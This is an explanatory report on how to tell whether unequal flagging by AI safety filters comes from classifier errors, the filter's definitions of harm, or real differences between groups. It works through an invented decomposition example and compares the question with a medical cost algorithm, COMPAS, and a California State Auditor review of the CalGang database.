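# Whether bias in AI safety filters comes from the model or the reference set

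## How a safety filter decides, and where unequal treatment can enter

An AI safety filter blocks, flags or removes text or images judged harmful. Companies run these filters on the web pages that go into a model's training data, on users' requests and on the model's answers. Some filters flag writing by or about one group more often than writing by or about another. This can happen because the software misapplies its rules, or because the rules themselves affect that group more, even when applied perfectly. A user whose harmless message disappears cannot tell which has happened, but the two problems need different repairs. For example, improving a filter's word list does not help if the fault is a classifier that misreads dialect.

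A filter's reference set consists of the written categories, named lists and labelled examples that define what counts as harmful. Someone has to choose its contents. In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) call the choice of what to filter a normative decision, one about what ought to count as harm.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a sentence about a religious group. Whether the filter blocks it depends first on written categories. Microsoft publishes four for the text filter on its Azure cloud service (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four severity levels from "safe" to "high" and a sample sentence for every level. An operator may also add a blocklist of words or names that trigger a flag wherever they appear, and the filter can block the sentence for containing one.

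Otherwise the sentence goes to a classifier, which developers have trained on labelled examples. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a 2026 description of an openly available filter model, shows how written categories become examples. A generator produces harmful prompts for each narrow subcategory, then harmless prompts that share a harmful one's topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. A further set of everyday prompts covers subjects such as health, education and programming. The harmless near-misses matter for fairness because, without ordinary sentences that name the religious group, little in the training data stops the classifier from treating the name itself as a warning sign.

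The trained classifier turns the sentence into scores. The small model in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) scores each of seven harm categories separately and compares each score with a threshold, 0.5 by default. If every score is below its threshold, the verdict is "safe". Otherwise it is "unsafe", followed by the categories that reached their thresholds. Developers can change the thresholds without retraining the model.

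Microsoft sets its threshold on severity instead, and by default its text filter blocks anything rated medium or above. Because Microsoft defines each severity level in writing, lowering the threshold to "low" changes the rule for what is blocked. The filter would then block even positive characterizations of identity groups, which the written definition places at that level. By contrast, moving a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 keeps the same rule and changes only how high a score a block requires.

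The effect of a block depends on where the filter sits. As Hao and colleagues explain, an input filter stops the request before the model generates anything, and an output filter withholds the finished answer. A filter on training data removes pages before the model is trained, so users never see a refusal they could complain about.

### Blocklists, trained classifiers and guardrail models

A blocklist only matches words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reproduces pairs of sentences from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate-speech detection. In one pair, the harmless sentence is "We fought hard for queer rights," and the other uses "queer" as an insult. A blocklist containing "queer" flags both, as its makers specified.

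A trained classifier can in principle separate the two sentences because it learned from whole examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of traditional classifiers curate thousands of examples under a written policy, and that the classifier infers a boundary from the labels without receiving the policy text. The classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes.

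The third design is the guardrail model, a language model trained to judge prompts or answers against a set of harm categories. Some recent guardrail models take those categories from their prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and the content to classify under it. The model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) comes with 28 default categories, which operators can extend, narrow or replace when they use it. An auditor can therefore change the category definitions without changing the model, which is hard to do with a trained classifier.

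This design still relies on human labels. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, so those experts' habits may affect how such a model interprets even a policy it was not trained on.

Older designs are still used alongside guardrail models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) traces a progression from checks for bad words through trained classifiers to models that can work from the policy, and describes large platforms combining small, fast models with slower ones. OpenAI does this too in areas such as self-harm, where small classifiers pick out the relevant content and a reasoning model reviews it. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. An audit of a layered system has to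 look at each layer, because the second layer can correct the first layer's false alarms but never receives the content the first layer missed.

### Counting who is flagged

Disparate impact means that a rule or system disadvantages one group more than another, whatever the intent. The phrase comes from United States civil rights law, where it has a narrower meaning. As the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains, the legal standard never prohibited every disproportionate effect. A claimant generally had to show with statistics that a particular policy caused a significant adverse effect and, if the policy's goals were legitimate, that a less discriminatory alternative could meet them. Federal agencies have been abandoning the standard since an April 2025 executive order. The term is still useful for describing unequal effects, as long as it isn't read as a finding of fault.

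Three rates describe how a filter treats a group. The flag rate is the share of the group's items that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of the group's harmless items that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of the group's harmful items that it misses. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 80 | 80 | 160 |
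| Harmful, missed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless, flagged | 45 | 120 | 40 |
| Harmless, passed | 855 | 780 | 760 |
| All messages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 13.3% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The filter flags a fifth of messages from groups B and C, compared with an eighth from group A. The extra flags in group B are all on harmless messages. Group C sent twice as many harmful messages as group A, and the filter's error rates are the same for groups A and C. Flag rates alone don't show this difference between groups B and C, but a short formula can split such gaps into their parts.

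Every figure in the table depends on who decided which messages were harmful. Meta's *False Positive Volume* counts a removal as a false positive when the content complied with the company's own Community Standards. Meta's *Precision* explains that reviewers find such cases by relabeling a sample of removed items under the same policies. (Precision is the share of removals that were correct, which is different from the false positive rate. In the table, precision is 40% for group B and 80% for group C.) Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024, excluding action against large spam attacks, may have been mistakes under the company's own policies. This method is a reasonable way to catch misapplied rules, but it counts the removal of a harmless post under an over-broad rule as correct. Finding those posts requires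 an outside standard, a judgement of harm made independently of the filter's reference set.

Audits also need to consider the two error rates together. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online-safety company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if an audit reports only false positives. A filter that recognises little in a language will flag little in it, which leaves its speakers unprotected. Lowering a filter's sensitivity to avoid flagging harmless messages in a dialect can also leave that dialect's speakers unprotected.

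### Three sources of a disparity

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested NSFW-T, an open-source classifier that screens prompts for image generators. A prompt for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop on the sheets scored 0.07 in standard English. A version describing the same scene, but written to resemble African American English, scored 0.69, above the filter's threshold of 0.5. No sensible rule against unsafe images covers this scene in any dialect, so this is a classifier error, meaning a decision that departs from the filter's own reference set. However, a language model wrote the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them, so the score shows a response to certain spellings and grammar that may not match how people write prompts.

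Suppose a training-data filter removes a clinic's web page about contraception because it contains one word from a blocklist. The filter has worked as the list's makers intended, and relabelling the removed pages under the list's own rule would find no errors. If such removals fall more often on one group's pages, the result is a definition effect, the part of a disparity that remains when the filter applies its reference set without error but that a better reference set would remove. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters and guardrail models, cites a 2021 study in which Dodge and colleagues documented that blocklists of this kind suppress non-pornographic content from queer people, sex educators and sex workers.

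Group C illustrates the remaining possibility, an underlying difference, in which groups differ in how much of their content is harmful by the outside standard. Barocas and Selbst (2015) made the general point to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, where they sorted discriminatory hiring models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Models of the second kind predict accurately, and so show how unevenly a trait is distributed. Accuracy does not settle whether anyone should act on the prediction. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, observe that even a perfect measurement of crime could reflect the history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

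Groups can also differ in the kinds of harmless content they produce or attract, which can distort comparisons of false positive rates. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When the comparison included only matching sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, a type of sentence that the test included for only some groups. Those eight errors still affected Black people, but they are weak evidence that GLM treats the same sentence differently when the group changes.

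### Borderline cases: scarce examples and skewed labels

Developers build the classifier from labelled examples, which also belong to the reference set, so some faults could be attributed to either the model or the reference set. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers who each find that their system works badly for women. The first is building a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women. The second is predicting which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. Adding data on more women makes no difference, because the problem is the ratings themselves, which he used as a substitute for actual qualification.

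A shortage of training examples from a group is a model problem when it makes the filter depart from its own rules. Those rules, applied faithfully, would treat the group's harmless messages as harmless, but the classifier was trained on too few of them to do so reliably. Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining the type of model that underlies NSFW-T. When they used only standard English, false positive rates for the five dialects differed from the standard-English rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When they divided a training set of the same size equally among standard English and the dialects, the gap disappeared. Even a set with 1% dialect examples brought it below 0.2 points. The labelling rule stayed the same throughout, and only the mix of examples changed. The test prompts came from the same machine translation as the training prompts, so the gap would probably be harder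 to close for real speech.

Bias from skewed labels counts as coming from the reference set. If annotators mark a harmless sentence in dialect as offensive, a classifier that does the same is reproducing what it was taught. Barocas and Selbst write that hiring models likewise treat their training examples as ground truth. The bias still comes from the reference set when the written policy was sound and the annotators misread it, because a trained classifier learns only from their labels.

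The same flag can therefore be a classifier error or a definition effect, depending on what caused it. If the people who labelled NSFW-T's original training data had marked dialect prompts as unsafe, the score of 0.69 would be a definition effect. Kim and colleagues showed that a shortage of examples alone can produce failures of this kind, so classifier error is the more likely explanation, though they did not audit the original labels. In general, if a gap shrinks when developers add examples labelled in the same way, a shortage of examples contributed to it. If the gap persists, the labels may be at fault, but an underlying difference could also explain it. Distinguishing between the two requires new labels based on an outside standard.

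### Gang databases as a comparison case

Police gang databases list people whom officers have recorded as gang members or associates, usually under written criteria. This report uses them only as a comparison and does not assume that any AI filter draws on them. The comparison is fair because such a database is a reference set with no machine classifier attached, so a classifier cannot have caused any racial imbalance in it. The possible causes are entries that fail the written criteria, criteria that are too broad, or real differences in conduct.

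Comparing a safety filter to a gang database is unfair in some respects. A filter judges words and images, but a gang database lists people, and a wrong entry can expose someone to police attention, which is more serious than a blocked web page. Officers also use discretion when they add names, whereas a blocklist matches letters, so a police list can contain misapplied rules even when no software is involved. Police lists are also harder to check independently. A second reader can judge a flagged sentence afresh, but nobody can inspect gang membership that way, and much of the evidence comes from the police. Suresh and Guttag give "arrested" as an example of a stand-in for "crime". Arrests depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop as well as on what people do, so an auditor who checks a police list against arrest records is partly checking police decisions against other police decisions.

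## Splitting a gap in flag rates into its parts

An auditor needs three numbers for each group to separate classifier error, a definition effect and an underlying difference. The first, f, is the group's flag rate. The second, r, is the share of the group's posts that are harmful under the filter's reference set, which is also the flag rate of a filter that made no classifier errors. The third, s, is the share that are harmful under an outside standard.

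Reviewers can get f from the filter's logs. To estimate r and s, they must judge each post in a sample twice, once by the filter's rules and once by the outside standard. If a classifier learned from labels alone, judging by its rules means labelling the new posts as the original annotators would have.

Because r and s cancel on the right-hand side, the following equation holds for any group and any filter:

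f = s + (r − s) + (f − r)

The term r − s is the extra share of the group's posts that count as harmful under the reference set but not under the outside standard, minus any that the reference set leaves out. The term f − r is the amount by which the filter flags more than its reference set calls for, and it is negative when the filter flags too little. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's splits the gap between their flag rates:

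gap in f = gap in s + gap in (r − s) + gap in (f − r)

The gap in s is the underlying difference, the gap in r − s is the definition effect, and the gap in f − r is the net classifier error.

### A worked example

The counts below are invented. Each group has written 10,000 posts.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by the outside standard (s) | 600 (6%) | 500 (5%) | 1 point |
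| Harmful by the reference set (r) | 1,400 (14%) | 600 (6%) | 8 points |
| Of these, flagged | 1,260 | 540 | |
| Other posts flagged | 540 | 160 | |
| All flagged posts (f) | 1,800 (18%) | 700 (7%) | 11 points |
| r − s | 8 points | 1 point | 7 points |
| f − r | 4 points | 1 point | 3 points |

The 11-point gap consists of an underlying difference of 1 point, a definition effect of 7 points and a net classifier error of 3 points. A flawless classifier would narrow the gap to 8 points. Narrowing it further requires changing the reference set, and 1 point would remain even if that set matched the outside standard exactly.

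A negative part can also offset the others. If the filter missed so many of group A's harmful posts that it flagged only 7% of the group's posts, the two groups' flag rates would be equal. The definition effect would still be 7 points, but a net classifier error of −8 points would cancel both it and the underlying difference. Equal flag rates are therefore weak evidence that a reference set treats two groups alike.

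The formula splits the gap as a difference in points, and an auditor who uses ratios instead may rank the causes in another order. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) shows that which of several classifiers is the most biased can depend on whether error rates are compared by difference or by ratio. Here, group A's flag rate is 2.57 times group B's, which is the product of 1.2 for the underlying difference, 1.94 for the definition effect and 1.10 for classifier error. The definition effect is the largest part either way, but classifier error ranks second in points and last in ratios. Points are easier to convert into a number of affected posts.

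### Where the formula comes from

Economists have often split pay and hiring gaps into parts like these. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues apply the method to software that screens people, such as job applicants. They argue that regulating discrimination is mainly a problem of attribution, because a gap in hiring rates isn't enough on its own to identify the cause.

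Their appendix divides the gap between two groups' average scores into four parts. The first, which they call structural disadvantage, is the difference in the groups' true productivity. The second arises when the designer trains the software to predict something other than true productivity. The third arises because the software has only some facts about each applicant, and the fourth because it learns its prediction rule from limited data. For a safety filter, the difference in true productivity corresponds to the underlying difference, the choice of what to predict corresponds to the definition effect, and the last two parts together make up the net classifier error.

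Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, reduce the four parts to three: differences in base rates, in measurement error and in estimation error. They point out that changing the algorithm and its data can address only the last two, since differences in base rates come from the surrounding society.

The choice of what to predict can affect whom a model selects. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department that trains software to find good officers. If the department defines a good officer by the number of arrests made, the software will rank applicants who are likely to make arrests above those who are likely to get on well with the community. They think using labels that record a human judgement is perhaps the most important way a designer can accidentally introduce disparate impact. Many of the labels used for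 safety filters record human judgements.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) studies software that rates applications. It shows that if a model predicts a biased label perfectly, it inherits the bias to the extent that its inputs reveal the applicant's group. Dialect and the names of groups can both give clues to a writer's group, so a text filter can reproduce biased labels even without data on who wrote a post.

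Kleinberg and colleagues are optimistic that software makes attribution easier. An outsider with the labels, inputs and training data can rerun the training and see whether a clearly better classifier was available. They add that this works only if companies have to keep those materials and give outsiders access to them. Rerunning the training tests only whether the classifier fits its labels, so an outsider still needs s to judge the labels.

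### Why error rates cannot reveal a biased reference set

An auditor who scores a filter against its own labels compares f with r and never uses s. In the example, this auditor finds that the filter misses 10% of harmful posts in both groups but wrongly flags 6.3% of group A's other posts and 1.7% of group B's. Those errors account for the 3 points. The auditor would attribute the remaining 8 points to group A posting more harmful content, although by the outside standard that explains only 1 of the 8.

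A better classifier makes the problem harder to see. Suppose the filter matched the reference set's labels perfectly, and every post that is harmful by the outside standard was also labeled harmful in the reference set. An audit against those labels would show both error rates to be zero in both groups. By the outside standard, however, the filter would be removing 800 of group A's 9,400 harmless posts (8.5%) and 100 of group B's 9,500 (1.1%), so a harmless post from group A would be about eight times as likely to be removed.

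Flag rates can also differ when both groups have the same error rates above zero. Suppose 14% of group A's posts and 6% of group B's are harmful. If the filter missed 10% of harmful posts and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the others in both groups, it would flag 14.1% of group A's posts and 7% of group B's. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows that a group's flag rate equals its harmful share times the proportion of harmful posts caught, plus its harmless share times the false positive rate. A reference set that raises one group's harmful share therefore raises its flag rate, even when the error rates are equal.

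Trying to equalise error rates can make matters worse. A classifier might flag none of the 800 group A posts that only the reference set counts as harmful, but still flag 540 of the other 600. By the reference set's labels, it would miss 61% of group A's harmful posts. An auditor might conclude that it leaves people exposed to harm and ask for more flags. But 800 of the 860 missed posts are harmless by the outside standard, so most of the extra flags would probably fall on harmless posts. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* makes the general point that requiring equal error rates may increase discrimination when the data contain measurement error.

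### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known real case is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Selection is a benefit here, so the disadvantaged group is the one the software selects too rarely. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs, without using race as an input.

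The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker at the score that triggered automatic selection, with 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on them. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

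Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulating a selection that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
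|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of label alone can produce a large disparity, since the training method was the same each time. The software's manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the design unchanged. The number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

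Checking a label may not need that much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the case with 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and reports that its tool could identify the least biased of the three labels from small samples.

The medical case was easier to audit than a safety filter would be, because no laboratory test can show whether a joke is hateful. Obermeyer and colleagues could check their count of illnesses against blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements, which showed the same pattern.

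Even without such a test, an auditor can ask how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) for COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. A popular reply attributed the imbalance only to different rates of rearrest, which depend on what the police do as well as on who reoffends.

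Fogliato and colleagues therefore asked what would follow if the two groups reoffended equally often. That would require another 12% of the white defendants to have reoffended without being rearrested. Under most assumptions about the scores these people had received, the disparities in COMPAS's error rates would then be larger than ProPublica reported. So an audit based on arrests can understate a disparity as well as overstate it, though this analysis does not establish that the groups reoffend equally often.

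### False positives and misses can cancel out

The term f − r equals false positives minus misses, as a share of all the group's posts. For group A this is 540 − 140 = 400 posts, or 4 points, and for group B it is 160 − 60 = 100 posts, or 1 point.

A much worse filter could produce the same figures. If it caught only 700 of group A's 1,400 harmful posts but flagged 1,100 of the others, it would still flag 18% of the group's posts, and the gap would still split into 1, 7 and 3 points. But it would miss half of the group's harmful posts, and its false positive rate for the group would double to 12.8%. Anyone who reports the three parts should therefore also report the false positive and false negative rates for each group.

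*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a classifier for remote job postings that had a low false positive rate but missed most of the remote jobs. In one set of postings, it wrongly flagged only 10 of 3,502 non-remote jobs (0.3%) but missed 44 of the 60 remote ones. It therefore flagged 26 postings in total instead of 60. An auditor who checked only false positives would have rated the classifier highly.

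Errors can also cancel out within r − s. Group A's 8 points could mean that the reference set wrongly counts 800 harmless posts as harmful and misses no harmful ones, or that it wrongly counts 1,000 and misses 200. In the second case, group A is both over-policed and under-protected. Auditors can distinguish these cases by recording whether each post is harmful by the outside standard, harmful by the reference set, and flagged, then publishing the count for each of the eight combinations.

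### Estimating the parts from a sample

Reviewers can judge only a sample of posts, so each part of the gap has a margin of error. The table shows approximate 95% margins, assuming the groups in the example came from a much larger stream of posts and reviewers judged a random sample from each group.

| Part | True size | 500 posts per group | 4,000 posts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying difference | 1 point | ± 2.8 | ± 1.0 |
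| Definition effect | 7 points | ± 2.5 | ± 0.9 |
| Net classifier error | 3 points | ± 2.6 | ± 0.9 |

With 500 posts per group, reviewers could be confident that there is a definition effect but could not tell the underlying difference from zero. The margin on the definition effect is 2.5 points when they judge the same posts by both standards, and would grow to 4.6 if they used separate samples of 500 for each standard.

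Because harmful posts are rare, a random sample must be large to include enough of them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) sampled 1,000 posts at random from the social network, and human annotators judged only 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27, or 22%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%, and splitting the 27 between two groups would leave too few to compare.

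Calculating r and f − r requires reviewing unflagged posts as well as flagged ones, although reviewing only flagged posts would take less effort. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, write that platforms typically report precision, which they estimate by having experts check a random sample of enforcement decisions. In the example, such a check would give a precision of 70% for group A and 77% for group B, but it would not cover the 200 harmful posts that the filter missed. Reviewers can still oversample flagged posts if they also sample unflagged ones and weight the two according to their real proportions.

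User reports offer a partial check on misses. Each confirmed report of a harmful post that the filter passed is a known miss, so the number of such reports sets a minimum for the total number of misses. Agarwal and colleagues explain in their theoretical paper that this kind of check is one-sided. Many confirmed reports can contradict a platform's claim to catch nearly everything, but a small number does not confirm the claim, because people may not have reported what they saw. Groups may also differ in how often they report, so their totals are a poor basis for comparison.

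Another way to save money is to have a language model judge the sample, but its mistakes distort r and s. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The auditor subtracts the model's false positive rate from the share of posts it judged harmful, then divides the result by the difference between the share of harmful posts it catches and its false positive rate. If 6% of group A's posts are harmful by the outside standard, a model that catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones would judge 10.1% of the group's posts harmful. The correction recovers the true share: (10.1 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 6%.

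The correction fails if the auditor applies one false positive rate to both groups when the model's real rates differ. If the model wrongly marked 8% of group A's harmless posts and 5% of group B's, the underlying difference would appear to be 3.7 points before correction instead of 1, and the definition effect would look much smaller than it is. To prevent this, auditors need human-checked posts from each group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends choosing those posts by the same random procedure as the main sample, because error rates measured on a convenient set may not apply elsewhere. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure also becomes unstable if the model barely distinguishes harmful posts from harmless ones, because the divisor is then close to zero.

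### The objection that no outside standard is neutral

All of these calculations assume that reviewers can find out s. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use "construct" for an idea, such as a teacher's effectiveness, that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) includes the toxicity of language among its examples of constructs. A definition effect is a mismatch between a construct and the measure that stands in for it, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that such mismatches cause many of the unfair results of software.

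Some constructs are also "essentially contested", meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Jacobs and Wallach give fairness as an example, and harm seems to be another. A critic could therefore say that the outside standard is only another reference set, written by different people, and that the term "definition effect" assumes those people were right. In the example, we can't show by arithmetic that the extra 800 posts from group A are harmless. Reviewers judged them harmless, and other reviewers might disagree, so it matters who sets the standard.

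This is a good objection to treating the 7 points as a measured fact, but much of the formula still holds. The net classifier error does not depend on s, so someone who rejects every outside standard can still split the 11 points into 8 that come from applying the reference set faithfully and 3 that come from errors in applying it. The company then knows that retraining the classifier on the same labels cannot remove the 8 points, and that to justify them it has to defend its definition of harm.

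If several standards are reasonable, comparing them shows how much the split depends on the choice. The underlying difference and the definition effect always add up to 8 points here, but under a second standard, by which 10% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's are harmful, they would be 5 and 3 points. The definition effect disappears only if the share of harmful posts really is 8 points higher in group A. Readers can judge whether that is plausible, much as Fogliato and colleagues let readers of their COMPAS analysis decide how many unrecorded offences are plausible. The split doesn't show whether a filter would behave as predicted under a new definition. Testing that requires changing the definition while keeping the same model.

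Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics, and they ask anyone who measures a contested construct to state which understanding of it they mean. An auditor can do this by publishing the outside standard together with posts on which it disagrees with the reference set, so that critics can read those posts.

Even if no standard is neutral, some are of little use as a check. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing one measure with another that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with other scores based on arrests because they share the same flaw. Similarly, an auditor who took s from a second filter trained on similar labels could find almost no definition effect because both filters had learned the same definition. The standard also has to give consistent results.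 Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, a change that reflects the scoring more than the teaching. Auditors can test the standard's consistency by having reviewers judge some of the same posts again a few weeks later.

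## Auditing a list for errors: California's gang database

CalGang is a database that California police and sheriffs use to share information about suspected gang members. In *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), the California State Auditor compared a selection of entries with their supporting documents. This kind of check measures errors in applying the rules, which correspond to f − r in the previous section. It provides much weaker evidence about whether the rules themselves were sound.

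### A gang first, then its members

Agencies had to enter a gang in the database before they could enter people as its members. Under the policy that applied in 2016, a group had to have at least three members and a common name, sign or symbol to be entered as a gang. Its members also had to engage, individually or together, in a pattern of criminal gang activity.

To be listed as a gang member, a person normally had to meet two of ten criteria. Some concerned what the person had said or done, such as admitting membership, while others concerned associating with documented gang members, wearing "gang dress" or frequenting "gang areas". Admitting membership during a jail housing interview was enough on its own. Officers could also list someone as an affiliate if they suspected the person of criminal activity and the person associated with a listed member.

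A mistake about a group affects everyone listed under it. If the group never met the definition of a gang, a person can satisfy two criteria for membership and still not belong in the database. Blocklists have the same weakness, because a filter that flags a wrongly listed word is applying the list correctly. In CalGang, one person's wrong entry could also help justify a friend's, because associating with a documented member was a criterion.

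### What the auditor checked

CalGang entries refer to records kept elsewhere, such as arrest reports and officers' notes on street encounters. The California State Auditor chose four agencies (the Los Angeles and Santa Ana police and the Santa Clara and Sonoma county sheriffs) and looked for the records behind 25 people's entries at each. Of the 563 criteria entered against these 100 people, 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. The auditor found too little support to justify including 13 of the 100 people at all. The share of people is lower than the share of criteria because each person had between five and six criteria on average and usually needed only two for inclusion.

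The agencies did worse on gangs. Three of the four add gangs to the system, but they could show in only one of nine cases that the gang had met the policy before entry. Sonoma's officer in charge copied other agencies' summaries into the database and then destroyed them, so he had no documents for any of his four gangs. When the auditor checked later, however, the groups from Sonoma and Santa Ana met the definition. The agencies' failure to show that they had done the required analysis does not mean they had listed groups that were not gangs.

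The 13% error rate applies to the 100 people the auditor reviewed, not to everyone in the statewide database. Even if those people had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8% to 21%. But the auditor took 25 people from each agency regardless of its size. Sonoma's sample contained 7 of the 13 people whose inclusion was unsupported, though agencies in Sonoma County had entered fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 150,000 people in CalGang. The Los Angeles police accounted for only 2 of the 13, while agencies in Los Angeles County had entered more than 64,000 people.

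A search of the whole database found errors that were visible without checking any paperwork. According to their recorded birth dates, 42 people were less than a year old when police entered them, and 28 of these had supposedly admitted to being gang members. The dates were most likely mistyped, so these entries are better evidence of careless checking than of people being wrongly listed. Other wrong dates extended how long records would be kept. Records were supposed to expire after five years without new evidence, but 257 had expiry dates more than a century away because someone had entered a criterion with a future date.

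The Sonoma sheriff's office objected that a missing document does not make an entry false. This is correct, so some of the 131 criteria may have described real events. But the California State Auditor replied that documents were missing for only about half of Sonoma's 48 unsupported criteria. For the rest, the auditor found documents that did not support the entries. One man was listed as having admitted membership during a jail interview, but according to the record, he said he was not currently a member and asked not to be housed with the gang.

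Few people challenged their entries. Since 2014, state law has required agencies to notify minors and their parents before listing the minor. The Los Angeles police received 5 challenges concerning 381 minors and removed nobody. Santa Ana, where an officer reviewed each challenge and telephoned the family, received 19 concerning 140 minors and removed 7. Because Santa Ana removed more than a third of the entries challenged there, the small number of challenges in Los Angeles is weak evidence that its list was accurate. Neither agency told families in its letters which criteria the child had met, so parents often had little basis for a challenge.

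### Unsupported entries and broad criteria

The auditor's results for each criterion help to separate error from definition:

| Criterion | Entries checked | Lacked support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission in a jail housing interview | 35 | 3 | 9% |
| Frequenting gang areas | 63 | 6 | 10% |
| Gang tattoos | 104 | 16 | 15% |
| Gang dress | 33 | 7 | 21% |
| Admitted membership | 136 | 31 | 23% |
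| Gang symbols or hand signs | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Associating with documented members | 98 | 28 | 29% |
| Arrest for a typical gang offence | 70 | 29 | 41% |
| Named by a reliable informant | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Named by an untested informant | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 563 | 131 | 23% |

"Frequenting gang areas" has one of the lowest error rates in the table, with support for 57 of 63 entries. It is also among the weakest signs of membership, because people who live in such an area can hardly avoid it. A rule can therefore do well in an audit against the written criteria even if it could easily put harmless people on the list. The auditor cited academic work making a similar point, that young people in gang-heavy neighbourhoods may find it hard to avoid meeting broad criteria.

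This error rate is low partly because the test was more lenient. For most criteria, the California State Auditor required the source document to contain the observation, but for gang areas it accepted what the people running the database said, even when the officer on the street had written nothing about the area. Some of the 57 might have failed the stricter test.

Of the 33 entries for gang dress, 26 had support, meaning that an officer had described the clothes as gang-related. The auditor accepted these descriptions without asking whether other people in the neighbourhood dressed the same way. A supported entry therefore matches the officer's notes, but the notes could still be wrong about the person.

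"Associating with documented gang members" failed more often, in 28 of 98 entries, because a reader can check whether someone else was present and whether that person was a documented member. Some of the failed entries had no record of anyone else being there. The other 70 entries had support, but it could be very weak. For the man who had denied being a member, association was the only criterion that held up, and the evidence was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented member had left. Correcting the false admission in his record would leave the association entry in place, because the criterion is broad enough for that evidence to support it.

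Together, the criteria for areas, dress and association made up 153 of the 432 supported entries, or 35%. We can't call all 153 a definition effect, because many of the people listed under them may have been gang members, and the auditor did not check membership against an outside standard. But two such entries were enough to list someone, so a person could be in CalGang even if every rule was applied correctly and there was no evidence of a crime.

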